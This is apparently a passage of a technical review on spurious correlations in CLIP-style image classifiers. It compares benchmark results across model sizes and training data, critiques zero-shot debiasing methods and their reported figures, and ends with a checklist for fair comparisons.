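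A class can be correlated with features other than the background. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) discuss the pacifier class in ImageNet, where pacifiers usually appear with babies.

Wang and colleagues average accuracy over the 45 animals and report the drop from the easy groups to the hard ones. Worst-group accuracy would be less informative on this set. For the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, the worst of the 90 groups is hognose snakes on grass, at 7.3%. The model also recognises only 17.2% of hognose snakes on bare earth, so the main problem is the snake's name or appearance rather than the background.

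The table gives accuracy on the hard photographs, then the drop from easy to hard in percentage points. LAION-2B has about five times as many pairs as LAION-400M. DataComp-1B and the DFN sets also come from the web, but their makers used trained models to filter out poorly matched pairs.

| Backbone | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | DataComp-1B | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 45.6 / 23.5 | 37.0 / 30.2 | 48.7 / 24.2 | 53.7 / 22.2 | |
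| ViT-B/16 | 56.6 / 16.5 | 52.2 / 20.9 | 53.2 / 20.0 | 64.2 / 16.1 | 70.6 / 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 70.3 / 15.1 | 63.3 / 17.6 | 66.3 / 16.0 | 79.9 / 9.4 | 80.6 / 10.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | | | 73.1 / 12.6 | | 79.1 / 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | | | 77.0 / 10.6 | | |

Larger backbones have smaller drops in every column. With LAION-2B, the drop roughly halves from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. Filtering the data also helps. ViT-L/14 loses 9.4 points with DataComp-1B and 16.0 with LAION-2B, although LAION-2B is twice as large. Adding unfiltered data helps little, since going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduces the drop by 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14.

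The halving looks better than it is, because the same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy less when a model makes few errors. On the normal-quantile scale used earlier to fit the score model, the distance between easy and hard accuracy falls by less than a quarter, from 0.54 to 0.42, between the same two LAION-2B models. That scale is rough for a task with 1,000 classes, but most of the improvement seems to come from recognising the animals better in both easy and hard photographs. In a related check, Wang and colleagues compared each model's hard accuracy with what its easy accuracy would predict, and found that model size and data filtering still helped more than data quantity.

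### Photographs chosen by one model's errors

Classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels lose less accuracy than CLIP on CounterAnimal's hard backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet drops by 15.4 points, and CLIP's ResNet-50 by 23.3. But this comparison of robustness is biased against CLIP, because Wang and colleagues chose the easy and hard backgrounds by looking at the errors of a CLIP model. Some of those errors are due to chance or to quirks of that model, and other CLIP models are more likely to share the quirks than an ImageNet classifier is.

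Their main reply was to repeat the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP. They called the result CounterAnimal-I. The drops on the two sets, in percentage points, were:

| Model | CounterAnimal (CLIP chose) | CounterAnimal-I (ImageNet model chose) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, OpenAI | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
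| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

Wang and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that the two kinds of training data contain different spurious features and that their procedure finds them in either. That is plausible, but the reversal supports the objection equally well, since whichever family of models is used to choose the photographs looks less robust. CounterAnimal can show that CLIP models have trouble with these photographs, but not that they depend on backgrounds more than ImageNet classifiers do in general.

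In their reply, they also looked at pretraining data. They used a search tool for LAION-5B, a still larger web collection, to count the backgrounds in the 100 closest matches for most of the animals. Ice bears appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals listed. The exceptions include the ptarmigan and the arctic fox, which appeared slightly more often on grass, the hard background, than on snow. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the drops are related to CLIP's training data, though a search for the closest matches may itself favour typical pictures.

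The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. For the model used to choose the photographs, it was 30.2 points with a single prompt and 23.5 points with OpenAI's 80 templates. Wang and colleagues concluded that their procedure had mainly overfitted to the single prompt. They left ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M out of their scaling analysis to avoid this bias, so the trend across the larger models is more trustworthy than the comparison with ImageNet classifiers.

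### How both scaling results can hold

The accuracy drop on CounterAnimal compares the same animal against two backgrounds. A model's bias towards the answer "ice bear" is present on both snow and grass, so much of its effect cancels. The gap on Waterbirds compares the worst group with an average over both classes, so a bias towards "landbird" can widen it even if the model barely uses the background. Larger models may therefore rely less on the background and still show the same gap.

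The label sets also differ. CounterAnimal uses names such as "flamingo" and "vulture", which appear in many captions, and a larger model trained on those captions can learn them better. Waterbirds uses "landbird", a rare word, so even a large model has few examples to learn it from. In the score model, a stronger class signal raises accuracy on unusual backgrounds even when the attribute signal stays the same, so scale can help on CounterAnimal without helping on Waterbirds.

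Larger models may also simply be better at difficult photographs. If the hard groups contain more awkward poses and distant animals, a better encoder will narrow the accuracy gap without becoming less sensitive to backgrounds. This effect should be small on Waterbirds, where the birds are matched across backgrounds.

### Results from 2026 on newer encoders

All the CLIP models in those two papers date from 2021 to 2023. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models, including Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. They measured worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars but did not use Waterbirds. UrbanCars has eight groups of composite pictures, each combining a city or country car with a city or country background and a city or country object, such as a traffic light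 or a cow.

Their prompts avoid some of the problems described earlier. On CelebA, the non-blond class has separate prompts for black, brown, red and grey hair and for bald people. On UrbanCars, they describe the cars as "sedan", "jeep" and so on, because "urban" and "country" would also match the backgrounds.

The table gives average results by model family. The rows for OpenAI's data and MetaCLIP 2 cover all models trained on that data.

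| Models | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data | 65.2 | 70.6 | 48.7 |
| SigLIP | 79.7 | 87.0 | 67.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 82.1 | 86.4 | 60.1 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 77.4 | 84.2 | 49.7 |
| Perception Encoder | 74.1 | 72.3 | 70.2 |
| MobileCLIP2 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 80.1 |

On CelebA, most newer model families do much better than the models trained on OpenAI's data. On UrbanCars, results are mixed and vary widely within families. One SigLIP model reaches 86.4% in its worst group, while a MetaCLIP 2 model with almost the same ImageNet accuracy reaches 31.2%. High overall accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model for such a task.

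Sarridis and colleagues compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in the size of their vision transformer. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was higher for the larger model in 10 pairs and lower in 16, with an average difference of −0.6 points. On UrbanCars, it was higher in 12 and lower in 13, with an average difference of −4.2 points.

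The last figure does not show that increasing model size lowers worst-group accuracy, because many of the pairs share a model and so are not independent, and the results vary erratically. For SigLIP 2 at 256 pixels, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars is 82.4% for the base model, 34.4% for the large one and 50.4% for the largest. Most of the published UrbanCars figures are multiples of 0.8 points, which is consistent with groups of 125 images and therefore a margin of error of up to 9 points. Sampling error cannot explain the 48-point fall from the base model to the large one. A shift in the threshold offset could, since this is again a two-class task. The accuracies of all eight groups would show whether it did.

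The relationship between model size and accuracy depends on the kind of image. Across all the models, the rank correlation was 0.52 when both background and object matched the car and 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlation between training set size and accuracy was about the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps only where the context is typical.

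They also conclude that curating the training data improves UrbanCars results by up to 25 points, because models trained on a filtered set called DFNDR-2B average 78.7% and models trained on a raw web crawl of similar size average 54.1%. They attribute the difference to curation alone, but the DFNDR-2B models appear to be mostly MobileCLIP2 models, which also differ in design and training method.

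In other rows of their results, models trained on DataComp-1B and on CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered set from the same source, both average 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, models trained on the filtered set average 81.1%, against 52.7% for those trained on the unfiltered set. The benefit of filtering depends on the task, though these averages also cover different mixtures of backbones.

On scenes, smaller patches may help more than a larger model. In seven comparisons that changed only the patch width, going from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average, but raised it by 1.6 on CelebA. On CounterAnimal, ViT-B/16 also has a smaller drop than ViT-B/32 with every training set. Smaller patches probably make it easier to separate an object from its surroundings, which matters less when a face fills the picture.

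On Waterbirds itself, Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested SigLIP 2 and an older CLIP model trained on LAION data, both with a ViT-B/16 backbone. SigLIP 2 was no better, with 72.4% average accuracy and 50.9% in the worst group, compared with 74.5% and 51.3% for CLIP. They used equal numbers of test images in the four groups, so the averages are not comparable with most others in this report.

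To see how the encoders combine an object with its background, Zaazou and Thomas also pasted objects onto scenes. They embedded the object, the scene and the composite separately, then measured the cosine similarity between the composite's embedding and the sum of the other two. Across 300,000 composites, the similarity averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2, all with ViT-B/16. The researchers infer that SigLIP 2 and CLIP keep a strong trace of the background. The scores give this some support, but they would also be high if all of a model's image embeddings pointed in roughly the same direction regardless of content.

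Multimodal chat models, which pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, could in principle reason about the animal and ignore the background. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones on CounterAnimal with 20 candidate names per animal. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on easy photographs to 39.7% on hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 dropped further on the same task, from 86.4% to 72.1%, but was far more accurate on both kinds of photograph. Changing the question lowered the chat models' accuracy, so their scores depend partly on how they were asked. Both chat models are from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

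## Judging methods that claim to raise worst-group accuracy

A newer or larger CLIP model does not reliably do better on the worst group, so many papers try to correct an existing model instead. For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, they report corrected worst-group accuracies from 45% to 87%. These figures alone are not enough to rank the methods, because some methods use only words while others use labelled photographs, and the zero-shot accuracy before correction ranges from 26% to 45%. A few of the published comparisons also contain copying errors.

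### Editing the class prompts

Orth-Cali, from Chuang and colleagues, removes the background from the two class embeddings. Let the columns of a matrix A be the embeddings of prompts that describe only a background, such as "This is a picture of a forest." Multiplying a class embedding by

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

removes everything that lies along those prompts. A handful of prompts may describe the backgrounds badly, so a calibration step adds pairs of prompts that name the same bird on different backgrounds. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of one such pair and S is the set of pairs, the full correction is

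P = P₀ ( I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ )⁻¹

The inverse shrinks the directions in which the paired prompts differ, and a larger λ shrinks them more.

Most of the gain comes from the calibration. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, P₀ alone raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 48.1%, and the full correction raised it to 74.0%. When the pairs named the backgrounds but not the birds, it was 57.5%.

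The ideal words method also edits the class embeddings, by the averaging over backgrounds described earlier.

Both methods require the user to name the spurious attribute. Ishizaki, Yamagami and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Calibration Approach to Knowledge-free Group Robust Classification*, try to avoid this with Spurious Subspace Mining. The method automatically captions the training images and extracts keywords, or collects Wikipedia nouns that match the images. It then clusters the words' embeddings, picks the cluster closest to the class prompts, and removes it with Orth-Cali's formula.

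A spurious attribute correlates with the classes, so its words should lie near the class prompts. But words for the birds themselves should lie near those prompts too, and removing them would weaken the class signal. On Waterbirds, the captions supplied 40 words in two clusters, which left only two candidates for removal. Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.2% to 79.4% with captions and to 69.0% with Wikipedia nouns. The numbers of words and clusters differ for every dataset and word source, and Ishizaki and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. Choosing them by worst-group accuracy would require group labels.

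### Editing the image embedding

RoboShot, the method of Adila and colleagues, asks a language model for misleading differences between the classes (such as water and land backgrounds) and for real ones (such as long and short beaks). The difference between the two text embeddings in a pair, rescaled to length 1, gives a harmful direction v or a helpful direction q. For an image embedding u, RoboShot computes

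u ← u − (u·v)v, then u ← u + (u·q)q

with a rescaling after each removal. The first step deletes the harmful component and the second doubles the helpful one.

TIE, from Lu and colleagues, subtracts a fixed amount for each background instead:

1. Embed a prompt for each background a, such as "a photo with a water background", and rescale it to length 1. Call the result vₐ.
2. Compute λₐ, the average of u·vₐ over images with background a.
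3. Replace each image embedding u with u′ = u − λₐvₐ, using the background of that image.
4. Classify u′ with the ordinary class prompts.

The new score is u′·w = u·w − λₐ(vₐ·w). The last term is the same for all images with the same background, so TIE is equivalent to using separate cut-offs for land and water. Part of its gain can therefore come from correcting the threshold offset, as with the midpoint shift discussed earlier.

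Step 3 requires the true background of every test image. TIE* estimates it by choosing the background prompt most similar to the image, and a wrong estimate can lower the score. Consider the toy photograph of a waterbird on land, 0.3b − 0.7s. Suppose the land prompt points along −s, the water prompt along s, and λ is 0.7 for both. With the right background, TIE leaves 0.3b and the score rises from −0.20 to +0.36, so the image is classified correctly. If TIE* selects the water prompt, it leaves 0.3b − 1.4s and the score falls to −0.76.

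The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds. The last column shows results for the mean-centring control that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues ran with group prompts.

| Backbone | Plain | TIE | TIE* | Centred group prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 41.37 | 71.35 | 61.24 | 58.88 |
| ViT-L/14 | 31.93 | 78.82 | 61.60 | 66.51 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.36 | 52.96 | 34.11 | 58.41 |

Using the true labels adds 10 to 19 points. Without them, the correction does not help ResNet-50. On CelebA, the versions with and without true labels differ by at most 2.6 points, presumably because CLIP recognises gender more reliably than it recognises backgrounds.

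Lu and colleagues also tried a compromise for ViT-B/32, using labelled examples to train a small network to recognise the background. With 1,000 examples, worst-group accuracy nearly matched TIE's.

Centred group prompts need the names of the backgrounds and a collection of unlabelled images, which is about what TIE* needs. Their worst-group accuracy is higher than that of TIE* on two of the three backbones and 9 points higher on average. A new method with similar requirements should have to beat them.

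### Rescaling the similarities

DAT (Density-Aware Translation), from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, changes the similarity scores but not the embeddings. It keeps a set of reference photographs for each group and lowers a group's score when the test image is unlike that group's references.

The measure of unlikeness, D, compares distances. Let z be the image's embedding, and let dist(z) be the distance from z to its k-th nearest reference image in group (y, a). Then

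D(y, a) = (1/k) Σ dist(z) / dist(o), summed over the k nearest references o

A value well above 1 means that z lies in a sparser region than the references around it. With s(y, a) for the similarity to a group prompt, s(y) for the similarity to the class prompt, and M for the number of backgrounds, the full update is

s′(y, a) = s(y, a) / (D(y, a) + ε)^λ

s′(y) = ( Σₐ s′(y, a) + s(y) ) / (M + 1)

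The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The classifier picks the class y with the largest value among all s′(y, a) and s′(y).

On Waterbirds, DAT uses k = 10, λ = 10 and 56 references per group. The exponent λ has a large effect. Suppose the wrong group has a similarity of 0.250 and a D of 1.02, and the right group has 0.240 and 1.00. With λ = 1, the corrected scores are 0.245 and 0.240, so the wrong group still scores higher. With λ = 10, they are 0.205 and 0.240, so the right group scores higher. A 2% difference in D then outweighs a 4% difference in similarity, so the reference photographs can affect the prediction more than the prompts do.

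The paper's theorem supports this reading. If log D follows the density of each group closely enough, DAT's score is the text similarity plus a multiple of the log-likelihood of the image under that group, up to a bounded error. That likelihood comes from labelled photographs, so DAT combines a zero-shot classifier with a small classifier built from examples. The obvious control is to test the second classifier alone, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues do not report this. When they replaced D with the plain distance to the k-th neighbour, ViT-B/32 reached 71.49%, compared with 75.08% for DAT. The particular density measure therefore seems to account for only a small part of the gain.

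One of their measurements does not fit the explanation. For ViT-L/14, photographs of waterbirds on land had higher D values against the references for their own group than against those for landbirds over water. The formula would therefore lower the correct group's score more than the wrong group's. Either the description of the plot is reversed or the gain on these photographs has another source, such as the scores of the other two groups.

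### What "zero-shot" means in each method

| Method | What it changes | Who names the attribute | Images it needs | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orth-Cali, ideal words | Class embeddings | User | None | None |
| Spurious Subspace Mining | Class embeddings | Nobody | Training images | None |
| RoboShot | Image embeddings | Language model | None | None |
| TIE | Image embeddings | User | Images for the averages | True attribute of each test image |
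| TIE* | Image embeddings | User | Images for the averages | None |
| DAT | Similarity scores | User | 224 training images | Class and attribute |
| DAT* | Similarity scores | User | Training images | Class |
| Linear probes, adapters | An added layer | Nobody | Whole training set | Class |

The table leaves out labels used to choose settings, which few of the papers account for.

On Waterbirds, DAT uses 56 reference images per group. The smallest training group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images, so DAT uses all of them and its procedure for selecting images near the group's mean has no effect there. On CelebA, DAT uses 128 images per group from the validation split.

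DAT* replaces the attribute labels with CLIP's predictions, but it still needs class labels because it sorts the references by their true class. Using predicted attributes also lowers accuracy compared with DAT, from 75.08% to 64.02% on ViT-B/32, from 83.33% to 79.75% on ViT-L/14, and from 75.08% to 63.71% on ResNet-50.

That loss is larger than the paper's noise test suggests. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues put up to 15% of the references in the wrong group, DAT's worst-group accuracy stayed within 3 points of the original. CLIP's mistakes may lower accuracy more because the groups differ so much in size. If CLIP misclassified the background of 5% of the 1,057 training waterbirds over water, it would add about 53 wrong images to the group of waterbirds over land, which should contain 56.

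The paper defends the term "zero-shot" by noting that the references never update the model's parameters and that DAT uses no test images during training. It adds that earlier methods also use extra data. TIE's public code computes its averages from the training split, PerceptionCLIP can use image retrieval and a language model to list contexts, and one variant of RoboShot learns a projection from unlabelled training images and about 100 labelled validation images.

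The comparison is still unequal, though the defence is right that "zero-shot" had already become a loose term. A method can keep its parameters fixed and still depend on labels. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier has no trained parameters, but it uses labelled examples, and nobody would call it zero-shot. TIE computes its averages without class labels, and RoboShot uses labelled validation images only in an optional variant. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also cite a definition of zero-shot learning as the classification of unseen classes, but DAT's references include labelled examples of both bird classes.

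TIE uses no class labels, but someone must label the background of each new photograph before TIE can classify it. That may be realistic when the camera's location is known, but much less so for pictures from the web.

### The reported figures for ViT-L/14

Here are the results on Waterbirds, with each paper's own plain baseline. The contrastive adapter, a trained layer discussed below, is from Zhang and Ré.

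| Method | Source of the figure | Plain worst group | Corrected worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboShot | Adila and colleagues | 27.3 | 45.2 |
| TIE* | Lu and colleagues | 31.93 | 61.60 |
| Ideal words | Lu and colleagues | 31.93 | 64.17 |
| Orth-Cali | Chuang and colleagues | 45.3 | 68.8 |
| TIE | Lu and colleagues | 31.93 | 78.82 |
| Spurious Subspace Mining | Ishizaki and colleagues | 44.2 | 79.4 |
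| DAT* | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 31.93 | 79.75 |
| DAT | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 31.93 | 83.33 |
| Contrastive adapter | Zhang and Ré | 25.7 | 86.9 |

The best figure without labels of any kind is 79.4%, though that method's settings may have depended on labels. TIE* and DAT* both predict the background, but DAT* also uses the known classes of its reference images, which could account for much of its 18-point lead. DAT leads TIE by 4.5 points, or 29 images in a group of 642, and each method uses a kind of label that the other lacks.

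The size of a gain also depends on which paper the baseline figure comes from. Orth-Cali reaches 68.8% in its own paper, 67.1% in the comparison by Ishizaki and colleagues, and 58.56% in the one by Lu and colleagues. With ResNet-50, it reaches 74.0% in its own paper and 64.80% in Lu and colleagues' comparison. DAT's 75.08% is a gain of 1 point over Orth-Cali's own ResNet-50 result, though the prompts differ.

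Gaps between average and worst-group accuracy are even harder to compare. For RoboShot with ViT-L/14, Adila et al. and Lu et al. report nearly the same worst-group accuracy (45.2% and 45.17%) but averages of 79.9% and 64.43%, so the gap is 34.7 points in one paper and 19.26 in the other. The two papers probably weight the groups differently when computing the average.

### What happens when others run the methods

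Ye and colleagues ran TIE* and RoboShot themselves to compare them with SAGE, their prompt-selection method. The table shows the worst-group accuracies they measured for both methods on Waterbirds next to the earlier figures. The earlier TIE* figures and the earlier RoboShot figure for ResNet-50 come from Lu and colleagues. The other earlier RoboShot figures come from Adila and colleagues.

| Model | TIE*, earlier | TIE*, re-run | RoboShot, earlier | RoboShot, re-run | Plain, in the re-run |
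|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.11 | 34.1 | 26.61 | 27.6 | 41.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 61.24 | 55.8 | 54.4 | 39.3 | 27.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 61.60 | 39.1 | 45.2 | 48.1 | 27.6 |
| ALIGN | 52.49 | 42.2 | 41.0 | 38.3 | 50.0 |
| AltCLIP | – | 21.0 | 54.8 | 54.2 | 37.2 |

TIE* lost 22.5 points on ViT-L/14. It still did better than the plain classifier there and on ViT-B/32, but worse on the other three models. On CelebA with AltCLIP, it reduced worst-group accuracy from 80.2% to 48.6%.

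The background prompts probably do not explain the ViT-L/14 result. In the earlier comparison of background wordings by Lu and colleagues, TIE* never fell below 45.90% on this backbone. An implementation error is possible, but the ResNet-50 result matches the original almost exactly. Different pretrained weights or class prompts are more likely explanations, and Ye and colleagues state neither. The re-run does not prove the original figure wrong, but it does mean that TIE* cannot be expected to reach 61.60% on every ViT-L/14 model.

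RoboShot's results were within 3 points of the earlier figures on four of the five models but 15 points lower on ViT-B/32. Whether a method looks reproducible can therefore depend on which model a reader checks.

Even within one paper, the ranking of methods can change with the prompt. With the standard background prompts on ViT-B/32, TIE* scored 61.24% and Orth-Cali 54.99%. When Lu and colleagues reduced the background prompts to bare labels, Orth-Cali scored higher, at 64.08% to 56.14%. With the template "A photo with a spurious feature, ...", the two were within half a point of each other, at about 67%. TIE, which is given the true backgrounds, stayed between 69% and 72% with all three sets of prompts.

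### Checking copied rows

Most comparison tables mix new results with rows from earlier papers. When a table prints the gap, subtracting the worst-group accuracy from the average is a quick check. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues appear to have taken their baselines from Lu and colleagues, and three of the ResNet-50 rows on Waterbirds fail it:

| Row | Worst group and average, as copied | Printed gap | Gap by subtraction | Original worst group and average |
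|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboShot | 69.60 / 96.05 | 42.45 | 26.45 | 26.61 / 69.06 |
| Orth-Cali | 60.84 / 84.47 | 19.67 | 23.63 | 64.80 / 84.47 |
| Ideal words | 39.90 / 79.48 | 40.39 | 39.58 | 39.09 / 79.48 |

The printed gap matches the original in all three rows, so the error must be in the accuracies. For RoboShot, the original average of 69.06% seems to have moved into the worst-group column with two digits swapped. The mistake makes RoboShot look like the second-best method on this backbone when it was worse than the plain classifier.

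The Orth-Cali error inflates the paper's headline claim that DAT beats the strongest earlier method by roughly 4 to 14 points, depending on the backbone. The 14-point lead is DAT's 75.08% minus the erroneous 60.84% for Orth-Cali. With the original 64.80%, the lead is 10.3 points, so the range should be roughly 4 to 10.

Checking the gap by subtraction does not catch a copying error if someone recalculated the gap afterwards. Orth-Cali's ViT-L/14 result is 58.56% in the original and 58.86% in the copy, and each figure matches the gap listed beside it, so only comparing the copy with the original reveals the difference.

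The same paper also compares methods under two templates for the background prompt. The column for the longer template repeats the default-prompt figures for every corrected method. It lists TIE* at 61.24% and DAT* at 64.02%, but Lu and colleagues measured 67.60% for TIE* with the longer template. The claim that DAT* does best with both templates is therefore unsupported for the longer one.

New results also need checking, because their reported figures can be inconsistent. The DAT paper reports a gap of 6.42 points for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, but the accuracies it lists give a gap of 6.24. On CelebA, it reports two worst-group accuracies for DAT with the same backbone, 84.94% and 85.35%, and only the second matches the reported gap of 1.19 points.

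Repeated entries are another warning sign. Chuang and colleagues report 61.4% worst-group accuracy, 86.4% average accuracy and a 25.0-point gap for projection without calibration, both with ResNet-50 on CelebA and with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds. Different models and datasets are unlikely to produce the same figures by coincidence, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

Whole-number checks can also show that two rows come from different test images. DAT and its variants have five different worst-group accuracies on CelebA for ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50. All five match whole numbers of correct answers out of 177, and none matches a whole number out of 180, the number of blond men in the standard test split. The missing images hardly change the results, but they suggest that the copied baselines and the new method were not tested on exactly the same images. DAT did not improve worst-group accuracy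 on ViT-B/32, where its 78.53% would be 139 of 177 correct and the plain classifier's 78.89% is probably 142 of 180.

### What trained layers show

A linear probe is an ordinary linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings. An adapter is a small network that transforms the embedding before the usual comparison with the class prompts:

f(u) = W₂ᵀ σ(W₁ᵀu)

W₁ maps the embedding to fewer dimensions, σ sets negative values to zero, and W₂ maps the result back. Both methods use class labels for the whole training set and leave CLIP itself unchanged.

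The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent. The figures are from Zhang and Ré, some as reproduced by Chuang and colleagues.

| Backbone | Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Plain zero-shot | 36.6 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 81.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Linear probe | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Adapter | 60.8 / 96.0 | 36.1 / 94.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Contrastive adapter | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 |
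| ViT-L/14 | Plain zero-shot | 25.7 / 87.3 | 62.1 / 71.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | Linear probe | 65.9 / 97.6 | 28.3 / 94.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | Adapter | 78.4 / 97.8 | 36.7 / 94.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | Contrastive adapter | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 |

Ordinary training raises average accuracy in every case, but on CelebA it lowers worst-group accuracy by 25 to 62 points. With a linear probe, ResNet-50's gap between average and worst-group accuracy grows from 7.9 points to 82.8. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training images, so a classifier can ignore them with almost no loss in average accuracy. Only 15% of the training images show blond people, which probably also biases the trained classifiers towards "not blond".

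On Waterbirds, the same kind of probe lowers worst-group accuracy to 7.9% with a ResNet-50 backbone but raises it to 65.9% with ViT-L/14. A plausible reason is that the larger encoder represents the birds more clearly, so the probe gains less from using the background.

Zhang and Ré designed the contrastive adapter for cases where ordinary training fails. They observed that worst-group accuracy is low when images of the same class lie far apart in the embedding space. The adapter's extra loss term pulls these images together and pushes apart nearby images of different classes. The method uses no group labels in training. Across nine benchmarks, it raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56.0 points over zero-shot classification while training only 0.1% to 0.3% as many parameters as the original model.

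These results add to the earlier evidence that CLIP's embeddings already contain most of the information a classifier needs. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* supports the same conclusion with even fewer trained parameters. It removes the class prompts' directions from the image embeddings and trains a deliberately biased classifier on what remains. It uses that classifier to guess each image's group, then learns weights for every group and sums them within each class. The paper reports a higher average worst-group accuracy than earlier methods while training less than 0.01% of the parameters, again without group labels in training.

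Trained layers show how much zero-shot corrections could still improve, but ranking the two together is unfair to both. For someone with no labelled images, a correction that uses only words and reaches 70% worst-group accuracy may be more useful than an adapter that reaches 87%. And if a method that uses 224 labelled images outscores zero-shot classification, it has not done so on equal terms.

The comparison by Chuang and colleagues may also help explain why Zhang and Ré list two worst-group accuracies for plain ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. The unexplained second pair of figures, 49.8% worst-group and 91.0% average, is identical to the result for WiSE-FT, which mixes a zero-shot classifier with a linear probe. For ViT-L/14, WiSE-FT's result is identical to the linear probe's. The simplest explanation is that the chosen mixture was all zero-shot for ResNet-50 and all linear probe for ViT-L/14.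 If so, the 49.8% is a zero-shot result from a slightly different set-up, and 13 points of WiSE-FT's apparent gain on ResNet-50 did not come from mixing.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Run the plain classifier and every competing method with the same weights, image size, class prompts and test images. Mark any row copied from another paper.
- List what each method uses: attribute names, unlabelled images, class labels and attribute labels. Include labels that helped to choose prompts or settings.
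- Give the baselines the same information. A method with 56 labelled images per group needs a small classifier trained on those images beside it.
- Include cheap controls, such as a shifted cut-off, centred group prompts and a randomly chosen template.
- For every method, report the details listed in the measurement procedure earlier, and publish the individual predictions.
- Test several backbones and several wordings for the attribute, and report the cases where the method does worse than the plain classifier.
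- Subtract the worst-group accuracy from the average in every row, and compare copied figures with their source.
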